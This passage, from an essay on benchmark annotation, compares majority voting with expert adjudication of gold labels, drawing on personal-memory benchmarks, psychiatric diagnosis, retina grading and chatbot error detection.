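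The small sample is a more important reason for caution. At level 3, the oncologists agreed on 11 of 14 questions. A 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 52% to 92%, which includes Munich's 61.4%. The MIMIC-IV records were also shorter, with a median of 29 documents over 3.3 years, which may have made synthesis easier. The second dataset therefore neither refutes the Munich pattern nor supports assuming that it holds elsewhere.

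### Agreement about preferences and traits

Benchmarks for AI assistants with long-term memory are closer to HippoCamp's subject. Several from 2025 and 2026 report human performance or agreement, but none of those below reports agreement separately for stated facts and inferred traits.

*CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest and reports separate figures for human accuracy. It uses long generated conversations for 20 invented users, with text, images and audio. Some questions ask for a fact, such as a detail about a pet, and others ask for a pattern, such as a habit of cooking at home. The evidence is either explicit, as when the user mentions the habit, or implicit, as when chopping and frying sounds recur behind voice messages about something else. People answered from text versions of either the full history or only the relevant evidence.

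| What people read | Fact, explicit | Fact, implicit | Pattern, explicit | Pattern, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the relevant evidence | 93.6% | 88.7% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| The full history | 90.2% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 82.1% |

When given the relevant evidence, people did about as well on patterns as on facts. When they had to read the full history, their scores fell by three or four points on facts and by eight to 12 on patterns. The main difficulty was apparently finding scattered evidence, which fits the many small errors and omissions in the myeloma study.

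However, CUE-Mem leaves little room for disputes about interpretation. Hu and colleagues gave each user a set of traits before generating the conversations, so every pattern has a correct answer. Each question offers four options, and reviewers removed samples with ambiguous answers or unsupported labels. In a real folder, nobody has decided in advance whether seven runs in 20 weeks count as a habit.

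Other projects measured agreement on a single kind of judgement. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), annotators checked whether a conversation conveyed a preference its script was meant to reveal. In *PairPref* (2026), they judged whether a known preference applied in a given situation, and in *BenchPreS* (2026), whether one applied to a formal message. *PrefDisco* (2025) had annotators decide which user attributes matter for a task. In *SimInter* (2026), annotators rated how well a person's past behaviour and an interview supported claims about that person, such as how picky they are.

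| Benchmark | Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Why Bother Me Again?* | Did the conversation convey the preference? | AC1 of 0.954 |
| *PairPref* | Does the preference apply here? | 99.25%, kappa 0.985 |
| *BenchPreS* | Does the preference suit this message? | Three annotators unanimous on 94.3% |
| *PrefDisco* | Does this attribute matter for the task? | Kappa 0.463 (three annotators) |
| *SimInter* | How well does the evidence support this claim? | Kappa 0.40 to 0.52 (near misses count less) |

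Agreement was high when annotators checked material that builders had written to have a clear answer, and much lower when they had to weigh relevance or evidence. The statistics and tasks differ too much to measure that gap. Some of the high figures reflect careful preparation. PairPref revised 112 situations before its annotators saw them. BenchPreS used its own authors as annotators, then removed the 5.7% of cases without a unanimous label, most of them borderline, so the benchmark no longer contains the disputes that would be most informative here.

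SimInter's annotators mostly disagreed about degree. Pairs gave ratings within one step of each other 97% to 98% of the time, and they usually disagreed over whether a claim was "supported" or "partially supported". By majority vote, 94.3% of the 105 claims had at least partial support, but only 41.0% had full support. A builder who turned these ratings into yes/no labels could therefore report that nearly all the inferred traits were right or that most fell short, depending on whether "partially supported" counted as a yes.

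### How far clinical records can stand in for personal files

A myeloma record resembles a personal folder in that many people wrote the documents over several years, some documents contradict others, and the answer depends on the cutoff date. The risk of missing one relevant file among dozens probably applies to personal folders too.

But medicine has standards of interpretation that personal life lacks. In one common staging system, a myeloma patient is in stage I if two blood measurements fall on the right side of published limits. There is no comparable limit for how many runs make a habit. The oncologists were also told to prefer the most recent document when statements conflicted. That rule works well for a current prescription but not for a routine, because one missed run doesn't end a routine. Even the level 3 questions are mostly about a patient's condition or eligibility on a given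 date, and none is about a preference or a habit.

Personal folders also contain records about other people and animals. When asked about the user's weekly health routine, the best agent on HippoCamp found genuine health records but attributed the routine to the user's pet. A patient's file rarely leaves this much doubt about whom a record describes. These differences suggest that annotators would disagree more about personal profiles than oncologists did about patients.

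Disagreements over HippoCamp's files may be milder than disagreements over an ordinary folder. Yang and colleagues kept only participants whose files showed stable habits and supported key personal facts with at least two independent files. They then combined several people's files into each of three profiles. Contributors could check that a profile was plausible, but no single person could confirm that an inferred habit was theirs.

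Publishing HippoCamp's raw agreement for each task family would be the simplest way to test the claim about profiling. If two annotators had independently labelled every question, the 60 or so profiling questions would be enough to detect a gap as large as Munich's 22 points, but a gap of ten points could easily go undetected.

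## Adjudicating a judgement about a person over time

To settle a question about somebody's habits, the adjudicator has to weigh many records, including some that count against the answer, and decide how much repetition makes a habit. The dataset's builder should write the rules for this before seeing the annotators' labels, because rules written afterwards can easily favour one annotator.

| Step | Stated fact, such as a notice period | Judgement about a person |
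|---|---|---|
| Fix the date | Find the version in force on one day | Set a cutoff date and the period the judgement covers |
| Resolve conflicts | Check whether one document replaces another | Decide which kind of record prevails for each kind of claim |
| Search | Open the cited passages and any amendments | Search the whole folder for support and counter-evidence |
| Define the answer | One value | Several claims, each tested separately |
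| Decide how much evidence is enough | One valid passage | A minimum number of occasions and a threshold |
| Record the result | The value, or "not stated" | Established, contradicted, conditional or "not established" |

### Three answers about a runner

In the HippoCamp example, the user copes with stress by running every morning except Wednesday. Besides the logs, messages and training plan, Yang and colleagues cite a photo of running gear laid out the night before and diary entries that mention more tension when the user skips a run.

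Suppose three annotators disagree about how to answer "What is the user's running routine?" for this runner, with a cutoff date of Sunday 23 November 2025. Their answers, the dates, the counts and a November injury are invented.

- Annotator A answers "The user runs every morning", citing the training plan, which lists a run for each day, and a voice memo in which the user says the same.
- Annotator B answers "The user runs every morning except Wednesday", citing the running log and a message of 9 September about legal-aid work that starts at seven on Wednesdays.
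- Annotator C answers "The user used to run in the mornings but has stopped", citing the log, which has no runs after 9 November.

All three cite genuine records, so checking their evidence links won't settle the dispute.

### The cutoff date and the period covered

A habit can start, pause and end, so the same answer may be right in October and wrong in December. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, the researchers took the date in each question from the patient's last available report and told the oncologists to disregard anything after the cutoff.

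Psychiatric diagnoses also need to be dated. *Diagnostic Shifts During the Decade Following First Admission for Psychosis* found that doctors can still misclassify patients more than two years after their first hospital stay, and recommends reassessing the diagnosis at every follow-up. *Using data linkage to electronic patient records*, which checked diagnoses in English hospital statistics, recorded separate diagnoses for a particular admission and for the patient's lifetime. The builder of the runner example has to make a similar choice, because "Has the user ever been a regular runner?" and "Is the user running at the moment?" have different answers on 23 November.

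Psychiatric researchers sometimes let experts use later records to judge an earlier condition. This can make the diagnosis more accurate, but grading an agent this way would be unfair if it had only the earlier files. If a December log showed the user running again, for example, the adjudicator would know that C was wrong. To use that log, the dataset builder would have to move the cutoff date and give the agent the log too.

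### Which record prevails

Under the oncologists' rule of preferring the most recent statement before the cutoff date, the runner's log would support C, because its latest entries show no runs. The same rule would count every break for a holiday or injury as the end of a habit.

Another rule from the AI system in the myeloma study transfers better. Under that rule, treatment that a patient received overrides a documented plan. For the runner, the log therefore takes precedence over the training plan on what happened. It also takes precedence over the voice memo on which days the user ran, because people often say "every morning" loosely. But the memo is better evidence of why the user runs, which a log can't show.

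A builder also needs to distinguish a statement that replaces an earlier one from a statement that adds to it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mem2ActBench*, test whether agents can use facts from old conversations to fill in the details of a tool call, such as the seat on a flight. A language model first arranges the user's statements into a consistent history. Human annotators then check a sample of its decisions using these rules:

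| Relation | Earlier and later statements | What to keep | Equivalent for the runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | "I prefer aisle seats", then "Actually, change that to window" | Only the window seat | "I've given up running" |
| Refinement | "I want Asian food", then "Let's go for sushi" | Both | "I run by the river" |
| Different scope | A hotel budget of $200, then a flight budget of $500 | Both, as separate facts | A morning run and an evening swim |

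If the model treats the request for sushi as an update, it deletes the user's broader preference for Asian food. If it treats the window seat as a refinement, it keeps two incompatible preferences.

"Every morning except Wednesday" doesn't fit either category neatly, because it agrees with "every morning" on six days of the week and contradicts it on one. The adjudicator should store the habit and its exception as one answer, so that the general statement can't later be used without the exception. A single missed Wednesday is only an event and doesn't change the routine.

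The model was worse at combining facts over time than at extracting them. Annotators accepted 96.5% of 200 extracted facts but only 86.7% of 150 decisions about conflicts, a gap of about three standard errors. These figures measure how often annotators accepted the model's work, not how often they would disagree with each other.

One published example shows how hard these decisions can be. A user's statements include a requirement for vegan lunches, a vegetarian diet with croissants and wine, and a preference for fish and vegetables. The model kept the vegetarian diet as an earlier stage but discarded the fish preference because it conflicted with the vegan requirement. But a person could eat fish, then become vegetarian and later vegan, so the fish preference could also belong to an earlier stage. Rereading the statements would not reveal the true order, because Shen and colleagues built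 the user's history from unrelated sets of conversations. An adjudicator working with a real folder could check the dates.

### Searching for counter-evidence

The minimal set of files that HippoCamp stores is usually enough to check a label for a stated fact, but a small set of supporting files can be misleading when the label describes a habit. For example, a log from Thursday to Tuesday would support "every morning" even if the person skips Wednesdays.

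The adjudicator should therefore ask what the files would contain if each answer were wrong. They would look for mornings that the user regularly missed as evidence against A, runs on Wednesdays against B, and signs that the user meant to start again against C. They should record what they searched, including searches that found nothing, separately from the evidence links.

A missing entry also needs care, because the user may have gone running with a flat watch battery. In the myeloma study, the instructions to the AI systems distinguish "not documented" (the record contains no information) from "no" (the record contains a negative finding). Nine blank Wednesdays in the log would be weak evidence without the message about legal-aid work that explains them.

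### How many mornings make a habit

There is no standard threshold for a routine, so the dataset builder has to choose one. Suppose a weekday counts as part of the routine if the user ran on at least 75% of those days, as an exception if they ran on 25% or fewer, and as "sometimes" if the figure is in between. The rule also requires the log to cover each weekday at least eight times.

From 1 September to 9 November, the log shows:

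| Mornings | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesdays | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| All other days | 54 of 60 | 90% |
| All mornings together | 55 of 70 | 79% |

Each of the other six days of the week has at least eight runs out of ten. The builder must also specify what to count. If the rule applied to all mornings together, as in the last row, the overall rate of 79% would pass the 75% threshold and "runs every morning" would become the gold label.

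The minimum number of weeks guards against coincidences. Suppose somebody skips a random 20% of mornings and has no regular exception. In a two-week log, the chance that they miss at least one weekday both times is

1 − (1 − 0.2²)⁷ ≈ 0.25

An annotator could therefore find a false "exception" in about a quarter of such logs. In a four-week log, the chance of missing the same weekday every week falls to about 1%. Real absences cluster around holidays and illness, which this calculation does not account for, so a builder should ask for more weeks.

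As with any convention, the agent needs to know the rule too. If the builder doesn't want to publish the rule, they can keep only items whose answer doesn't depend on it. The runner item can stay, because any single dividing line between 20% and 80% would make Wednesday the only exception.

### Testing the answer claim by claim

The adjudicator can now split the three answers into claims and test each one against dated evidence.

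| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user ran on most mornings until 9 November | Log: 55 of 70 mornings | None found | Established |
| Wednesday was a regular exception | Log: 1 of 10 Wednesdays; message of 9 September | Training plan; voice memo of 14 October | Established, because the log outranks both |
| Legal-aid work was the reason | Message of 9 September; the one Wednesday run, on 22 October, when the legal-aid office was closed | None found | Established |
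| The user has given up running | No runs after 9 November | Message of 11 November about resting an ankle for two weeks; photo of running gear, 23 November | Contradicted: the evidence fits a pause |

The gold answer combines the results: "As of 23 November 2025, the user's routine is to run every morning except Wednesday, when they do legal-aid work. They have paused since 10 November because of an ankle injury." No annotator gave this answer. B came closest but left out the gap in November, which C noticed.

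The scoring rule gives one point each for the morning runs, the Wednesday exception and the current pause. The reason for the exception is optional.

| Answer | Morning runs | Exception | Pause | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: every morning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| B: every morning except Wednesday | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| C: used to run but has stopped | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Gold answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 |

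C gets no point for the pause because "has stopped" would lead the user's assistant to forget the routine. For fair scoring, every question about a routine should ask for regular exceptions and current interruptions, whether or not there are any. The agent then knows what a complete answer includes without learning whether this user has an exception.

HippoCamp's LLM judge instead gives each answer a single mark from 0 to 5. This is simpler, but without a rule for each claim, the judge has to decide how much the missing Wednesday matters and may be inconsistent across items.

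HippoCamp's original question was about stress, which needs a separate claim. The user's diary entries describe more tension on days without a run, but most of those days are Wednesdays, when the user also has legal-aid work, so the work could be causing the tension. Entries from the two weeks of injury would be a better test, because the user then also missed runs on days without legal-aid work. Unless those entries show the same pattern, the gold answer should be only that the user believes running helps, which the voice memo supports.

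### How a vote loses the exception

A majority vote on the complete answers fails because all three are different. Voting on each claim separately produces the wrong answer. All three annotators accept the morning runs, only B mentions Wednesdays, and A and B both treat the habit as current. If an unmentioned exception counts as a vote against it, the result is "The user runs every morning".

C never denied the exception and may not have thought about it. Anyone who reads a few pages of the log can see that the user runs in the mornings, but finding a weekly exception takes more searching. Suppose each of the three annotators has an independent 40% chance of finding it. At least two will find it 35% of the time, and at least one will 78% of the time. An adjudicator who checks every exception that anyone mentions can therefore include it more than twice as often as a majority vote would.

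### Conditional answers and "not established"

Some judgements are true only under certain conditions. In HippoCamp's scheduling example, a professional event clashes with family commitments on the afternoon of 14 November 2025. The gold plan is to attend the event only if the user can reschedule their child's dental appointment and find reliable alternative care or pickup. Otherwise, the family comes first. Earlier conflicts in the files support this policy, because in them the user puts work first when other commitments can be rescheduled and somebody else can help.

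A vote between "attend the event" and "stay with the family" would discard the conditions on which the choice depends, and these are the main thing the files show about the user. An adjudicator can test each condition against past conflicts and give credit for both branches. If the files show that the dentist has no other appointments, that condition is settled and the gold plan should not be conditional.

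At other times there is too little evidence for any answer. In the myeloma study, oncologists had to tick an "abstain" box when the records up to the cutoff date didn't clearly support an answer. This discourages guessing, but some questions also offered "not documented" as an answer. Two oncologists who noticed the same gap could therefore appear to disagree because one abstained and the other chose "not documented".

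For the runner, a builder could define three results:

- **"No regular exception"** means that the log covers enough weeks and shows none.
- **"Not established"** means that the adjudicator searched the folder and found too little evidence to decide.
- **An abstention** means that the annotator couldn't answer, perhaps because they didn't understand a document.

"Not established" can be a gold label, just as "not stated" can be for a fact. The builder needs another reader before using an item only when a reader has abstained.

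Some psychiatric studies require a minimum amount of evidence before experts review a case. *Diagnostic efficiency and validity of the DSM-oriented Child Behavior Checklist*, a study of young Swedish patients, required at least six months of records after the first interview. It also required at least three later visits on record, unless a teacher had supplied important information or a senior clinician had assessed the patient. A dataset builder could require eight weeks of logs before anyone labels a weekly routine.

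### Who should adjudicate

HippoCamp's annotators belong to the groups that contributed the files. They may know, for example, that "LA, 7 am" in the calendar means legal aid and not a flight to Los Angeles, or that somebody else borrowed the running watch in October. They can also recognise a pattern that looks convincing but is false.

But an insider can fill gaps from memory without noticing. They may also trust their own description of themselves over the log, as the runner did in the voice memo. A HippoCamp contributor may have inside knowledge of only part of a merged profile.

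An outsider is in nearly the same position as the agent. If they can't work out what "LA" means from the released files, the agent probably can't either. This makes an outsider the better judge of whether the files alone make the question clear and support the answer, as HippoCamp's criteria require. However, an outsider may accept a coherent but false story, such as a routine based on somebody else's runs.

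An insider and an outsider can combine their knowledge if they have different powers. The outsider decides first, using only the released files, and the insider then reviews the decision. If the insider objects and cites a file, the outsider reconsiders. If the objection comes from memory, the builder can add a dated note to the folder for agents to read, or withdraw the item. The insider can therefore stop a false claim from becoming a gold label but can't supply an answer that the agent can't find.

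This takes more time than using one adjudicator, but only profiling items need it. In HippoCamp that would be about 60 of the 581 items. An outsider with both documents can adjudicate a question about a notice period.

### Best-estimate diagnosis and the LEAD standard

Psychiatrists have long had to make judgements about people from years of incomplete records, usually without a laboratory test to confirm them. *The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) describes two influential methods. In 1982, Leckman and colleagues introduced best-estimate diagnosis, in which expert clinicians review interviews, medical records and reports from relatives, then agree on a lifetime diagnosis. In 1983, the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer proposed the LEAD standard as a way to test a diagnostic interview. LEAD stands for longitudinal, expert, all data. Experts follow the patient over time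 and use every available source.

These methods treat relatives as witnesses. A relative may know more about the patient's past than any doctor, but their account goes into the file for the experts to compare with other evidence. Adding an insider's dated note to the runner's folder follows the same principle.

In the Swedish study *Diagnostic validity of the MINI-KID disorder classifications*, two senior clinicians read six months of a young patient's records and independently chose the diagnoses that best represented that period. They then discussed the case and returned to the records until they agreed. The researchers had planned to bring together all six of the study's clinicians for unresolved cases, but never needed to. However, the procedure began by extracting the original diagnosis from the record, which could have influenced both clinicians.

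Reported agreement can be very high. In *Screening efficiency of the Mood and Feelings Questionnaire (MFQ)*, two senior researchers made LEAD diagnoses for 30 cases without seeing each other's decisions. They agreed completely on ADHD, behavioural disorders and anxiety disorders, and had a kappa of 0.92 for depressive disorders. With 30 yes/no decisions, that kappa corresponds to one disagreement, but the sample is so small that the true disagreement rate could be as high as 17%.

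Agreement between two individuals also doesn't show whether another pair would reach the same final decision after discussion. Klein, Ouimette and colleagues (1994) used a more suitable design in *Test-retest reliability of team consensus best-estimate diagnoses*, in which 92 relatives of patients later received a second, independent diagnosis. The teams followed explicit guidelines for handling discrepancies between interviews, family reports and treatment records. A dataset builder can likewise have a sample of profiling items independently adjudicated a second time.

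Experts can also share a local habit. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* describes a project from about 50 years ago which found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones. Two American psychiatrists could have agreed with each other and still disagreed with most of their British colleagues. Psychiatrists responded by writing explicit diagnostic criteria. A dataset builder can similarly write down how many runs make a routine.

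More evidence doesn't always make a judgement more accurate. *Sensitivity of psychiatric diagnosis based on the best estimate procedure* compared diagnoses of 475 people, who were either patients treated for opiate addiction or their relatives and spouses. Adding medical records and family reports to an interview raised the diagnosis rates for all four disorders studied. The researchers thought this probably reflected better detection but acknowledged it could mean more errors. An adjudicator who searches a whole folder will likewise find more habits than one who reads ten files, and some of those habits may be coincidences.

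In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, two or three psychotherapists assessed each person from all the data collected over time, and the researchers averaged their scores instead of seeking consensus. Averaging suits a question of degree, such as how much support somebody needs, but it wouldn't work for the runner, because "every morning" and "has stopped" have no useful average.

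The most common criticism of these methods is that researchers don't explain how they applied them. Eijsbroek and colleagues drew up 20 reporting standards and checked 30 randomly selected articles from 2022 and 2023. On average, the articles left out 33% of the standards. Most didn't report how the experts should weigh and combine the data, or how often the experts agreed. A second researcher checked six of the articles. After discussing their differences, the two researchers changed 19% of the first one's ratings, mostly from "sufficiently reported" to "insufficiently reported", so the true average is probably higher than 33%.

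Under the standards, researchers should state, among other things, the period covered and why it is long enough, the date to which the judgement applies, whether experts judged independently at first, and how they settled disagreements. To justify the period for the runner, the builder could write, "The log covers ten of each weekday, and the rule for exceptions requires eight."

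## What adjudication changes in the scores

Adjudicating disputes takes more work than counting votes, and it is worthwhile only if it changes the gold labels enough to matter. The most direct comparison of the two procedures is a nearly ten-year-old ophthalmology study. It used photographs instead of agents' answers, but it recorded the same specialists' votes and adjudicated decisions on each photograph and scored three versions of a model against both sets of labels.

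### Three retina specialists

Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors grade the damage from a photograph on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade photographs independently. The specialists then discussed each photograph they had graded differently until they agreed. The table compares their majority grade before discussion with the final grade for 1,813 photographs.

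| Adjudicated grade | Photographs | Vote agreed | Vote was lower | Vote was higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,478 | 1,469 | – | 9 |
| Mild | 125 | 62 | 58 | 5 |
| Moderate | 144 | 118 | 25 | 1 |
| Severe | 50 | 36 | 13 | 1 |
| Proliferative | 16 | 15 | 1 | – |
| Total | 1,813 | 1,700 | 97 | 16 |

The majority-vote and adjudicated grades matched on 94% of the photographs. Weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more, was 0.91. But most of the photographs showed healthy eyes, which are easy to agree on. After adjudication, the specialists graded 210 cases moderate or worse. The majority-vote grade was also moderate or worse for 185 of these (88.1%), but it was "no disease" for 22 of the other 25. Majority voting also missed nearly half of the mild cases.

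Majority voting still helped, since the specialists individually found only 74.4% to 82.1% of the moderate-or-worse cases, but it couldn't recover a sign of disease that only one of the three had noticed.

Krause and colleagues also compared the adjudicated grades with the majority grades of a second group, three general ophthalmologists. The grades differed on 193 photographs, and a retina specialist reviewed each one to find the cause. In 69 of them, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. In another 39, the disagreement was about whether a mark was real or an artifact, such as dust on the lens, and in 30 it was about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage.

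Other grades changed because the retina specialists had changed the definitions, and not necessarily because they had seen anything new. They found that the standard definitions left gaps, for example on whether an eye with numerous haemorrhages was moderate or severe, and agreed on more precise ones during the sessions.

### How the reference changed a model's measured gain

Krause and colleagues then scored an earlier image model, the same model with sharper input images, and a full model with more training data and other improvements. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random photograph with the disease than to a random one without it. These are the results for moderate or worse disease:

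| Gold labels | Earlier model | Sharper images | Full model | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.034 |
| Adjudicated | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 | 0.044 |

The three models rank in the same order in both rows, and the full model's score is the same. But the total gain is about 30% larger with adjudicated labels. Sharper images account for about three-quarters of the gain with voted labels but only about two-fifths with adjudicated labels, so the other changes mattered more. A team that used only one of these rows to decide what to work on next could have chosen the wrong priority.

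For mild or worse disease, the choice of labels had the opposite effect on the value of sharper images. These images seemed to add less than one percentage point with voted labels, but raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 with adjudicated ones. A likely reason is that a microaneurysm fills a pixel or less of the smaller images and about seven pixels of the larger ones, so a model can detect more of them in the larger images. Voted labels count those detections as errors wherever the voters overlooked the microaneurysms.

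Krause and colleagues also found that scores varied less with adjudicated labels, which made it easier to tell whether a change to the model was an improvement. However, they had chosen the model's settings using 3,737 other photographs that specialists had adjudicated in a similar way. The full model may therefore have learned some of the adjudicators' habits, which would account for part of its larger gain.

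A more basic limitation is that this comparison treats the adjudicated grade as the truth, so that grade always counts as correct. If the specialists had persuaded one another that specks of dust were signs of disease, the majority vote would be scored as missing cases that didn't exist. A mistake that all three specialists shared would also count as correct. Testing the adjudicated grades would require outside evidence, such as a different kind of scan or the patient's later history.

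### From 2% precision to 90%

Cecil and Freedman measured a much larger effect in their September 2026 study of medical chatbots, which also supplied the earlier figures on missed errors. They collected 541 chatbot responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections and split them into sections. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers did the first pass of annotation. GPT-5, used as an LLM judge, separately looked for factual errors in each section.

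Two kinds of adjudicator then reviewed the 834 suspect sections. Medical experts judged from what they already knew, while fact-checkers had to find a published source and say how it related to the section. Both groups also read the comments from the annotators and the LLM judge.

Cecil and Freedman used these decisions to build three sets of reference labels. The first contains only the sections on which all first-pass annotators agreed. Each of the other two adds the decisions of one kind of adjudicator, who can overturn even a unanimous label. In the table, precision is the share of flagged sections that contain an error according to the reference, and recall is the share of errors listed in the reference that were flagged.

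| Reference labels | Sections | LLM judge: precision | LLM judge: recall | One annotator: precision | One annotator: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous annotators only | 1,339 | 2% | 83% | – | – |
| With medical experts' decisions | 1,730 | 90% | 71% | 87% | 21% |
| With fact-checkers' decisions | 1,688 | 90% | 80% | 75% | 20% |

The LLM judge's output is the same in every row. A hospital that saw only the first row would reject the judge for raising about 49 false alarms for every real error. In the other two rows, nine in ten of its flags are correct.

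The baseline for the 2% is unanimity rather than a majority vote, so it excludes all 402 sections on which annotators disagreed, where most of the errors they noticed would be. Annotators unanimously marked only six of the remaining sections as wrong, and the LLM judge found five of them. The 83% recall is therefore almost meaningless, with a confidence interval from 43% to 100%.

Cecil and Freedman don't report scores against a majority vote, but their figures put a ceiling on what its precision could have been. Five correct flags at a precision of about 2% imply at least 200 flags on the unanimous sections. A majority vote never changes a unanimous label, so at least 195 of those flags would still count as false alarms. Suppose, as the best case for the vote, that the LLM judge had also flagged all 402 disputed sections and the majority had called every one of them an error. Its precision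 would then be

(5 + 402) / (200 + 402) ≈ 68%

The real figure would probably be far lower, because the annotators seldom reported errors. Even so, adjudication raised the judge's measured precision to at least 22 points above the highest value majority voting could have produced.

The choice of adjudicator also changed the scores. Medical experts found errors in 692 of the 834 sections, and fact-checkers found them in 596. Scoring against the fact-checkers' labels instead of the experts' raised the LLM judge's recall by 9 points and lowered the annotators' precision by 12 points. The experts may have found more errors because they applied clinical knowledge that the fact-checkers lacked, or because the annotators' comments influenced them more.

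Medical professionals also missed most of the errors in the first pass. Measured against the medical experts' decisions, they found 12% of the errors, compared with 22% for students and 37% for AI researchers. The comparison is rough because the groups labelled different sections, but only the students and AI researchers had to look up a source.

A single overall rating would have hidden even more. Cecil and Freedman looked at responses that had only one or two sections, with an error in every section. The most common overall rating for these responses was "fully accurate".

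### The advantage of helping to build the reference

GPT-5's 90% precision is inflated because its own flags helped determine which sections the adjudicators reviewed. Adjudicators could confirm a real error that only GPT-5 had found and add it to the gold labels. When another system finds a different error that everybody missed, nobody reviews it, so it counts as a false alarm.

Suppose two detectors each flag 100 sections, 90 of which contain real errors, and both detectors find 75 of the same errors. If adjudicators review only the first detector's flags, the gold labels contain only the 90 errors it found. The first detector then has 90% precision and 100% recall. The second has 75% precision and 83% recall, although it also found 90 real errors.

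Cecil and Freedman measured the size of this advantage by running the same GPT-5 prompt nine more times without adjudicating the new flags. They also tried the prompt on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The figures for new runs are medians, measured against the reference that includes medical experts' decisions.

| Detector | Did adjudicators review its flags? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original run | Yes | 90% | 71% |
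| GPT-5, new runs | No | 82% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, new runs | No | 83% | 59% |

GPT-5 scored eight points lower on precision and four points lower on recall than in an earlier run. New GPT-5 runs tend to repeat the flags that adjudicators had already confirmed, so Gemini's lower recall doesn't show that it is a worse detector. Still, both models found far more errors than a single annotator did, so the main finding doesn't depend on GPT-5's advantage.

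Researchers who evaluate search engines check for the same problem with a "Leave Out Uniques" test, described in slides from CLEF, a European evaluation forum. They remove the relevant documents that only one team's system found, rescore every system, and see how much the ranking changes. A builder who uses an LLM judge to find suspect labels could do the same with the errors that only this judge found. The builder could also send a new system's unmatched findings to an adjudicator before counting them as wrong, but this would mean reviewing more items each time somebody submits a system.

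### The MedExpert check

Low first-pass recall could have been peculiar to one set of annotators, so Cecil and Freedman tried their method on MedExpert, an existing dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. They gave medical experts 124 sections on which the LLM judge disagreed with the published labels.

The judge flagged 65 sections that MedExpert's annotators hadn't marked. The experts found an error in 51 of these, or 78%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 87%. In the other 59 sections, MedExpert had recorded an error and the judge hadn't. The experts confirmed 32 of those errors and rejected 27, so they disagreed with the published labels both in sections where MedExpert had recorded an error and in sections where it hadn't.

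These percentages cover only sections already in dispute, so they can't be turned into an error rate for MedExpert. The definitions of an error also differed. MedExpert concentrated on mistakes that might cause clinical harm, while the adjudicators also counted minor ones, such as a wrong statement about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis (a test of the fluid around a fetus). But some of the unmarked claims looked dangerous by any definition, including one about how much bleeding is normal after the procedure.

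### Whether a second panel would agree

An adjudicated score means less if another panel would have chosen different gold labels. For eye photographs, panels mostly reach the same grades. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (2019), Ali, Basham and colleagues gave 499 photographs to five panels of three retina specialists. One panel met in person. In the other four, the specialists worked remotely and took turns reviewing each disputed photograph until they agreed. Weighted kappa between the remote panels and the in-person panel ranged from 0.921 to 0.963. Two of the remote panels used a rubric based on features of the disease, which helped them settle disputes in fewer rounds.

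Majority votes can be as repeatable as adjudicated grades. In *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018) had experienced readers grade photographs of 129 eyes on a finer, 12-step scale. They compared a single reader, a majority vote, and two readers with a senior adjudicator, repeating each procedure in full. Weighted kappa between the repetitions was above 0.8 for all three and highest for the vote. But the vote left 11% of images without a grade, compared with 1.5% under the other procedures. If those were the difficult images, losing them would have made the vote look more repeatable. They recommend adjudication because it gave high agreement while losing few images.

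Cecil and Freedman's pairs of adjudicators agreed much less, at 81% for medical experts and 67% for fact-checkers. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05 for the experts and about 0.15 for the fact-checkers (calculated from the published counts). The experts judged 89% of these sections wrong, so they would agree about 80% of the time by chance.

Part of the contrast with the eye panels comes from how the researchers measured agreement. Ali and colleagues included photographs that nobody found difficult, whereas Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators saw almost only disputed sections. Suppose two panels agree on all of 1,500 clear photographs but on only 70% of 300 disputed ones. Their overall agreement is still 95%. Weighted kappa also gives partial credit for neighbouring grades, which isn't possible with yes/no labels. In addition, three specialists who talk until they agree should be more consistent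 than one adjudicator working alone.

The tasks also differ. A retina specialist can grade a photograph using only the image and a scale that describes what to look for. Experts checking a claim about treatment have to draw on medical knowledge outside the text, and two experts may know different parts of it. They must also decide how misleading a statement has to be before it counts as an error. Some adjudicators counted faulty citations and missing information as errors, although the first-pass instructions had left these out.

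An agent dataset can contain both kinds of item. Two adjudicators with the same lease and amendment should nearly always agree on the notice period. Judging whether an agent's precaution was excessive, or whether a few weeks of running logs show a habit, is closer to judging the medical claims, and one adjudicator's decision is weaker evidence for these items.

### Scores change more easily than rankings

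If voting and adjudication give different gold labels on a share *d* of the items, and each answer earns one point or none, switching from one set of labels to the other can change an agent's score by at most *d* and the gap between two agents by at most 2*d*. The gap changes by 2*d* when one agent gives the voted answer on all of those items and the other gives the adjudicated answer. In the eye study, *d* was 6.2%, so switching labels could not have reversed a lead of more than 12.5 points in accuracy.

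Real changes in scores should usually be much smaller, because agents tend to gain on some of the changed items and lose on others. These gains and losses may not offset each other when agents differ systematically. For example, if most annotators repeatedly overlook amendments, adjudication will raise the score of an agent that opens every file and lower the score of one that stops at the first plausible answer.

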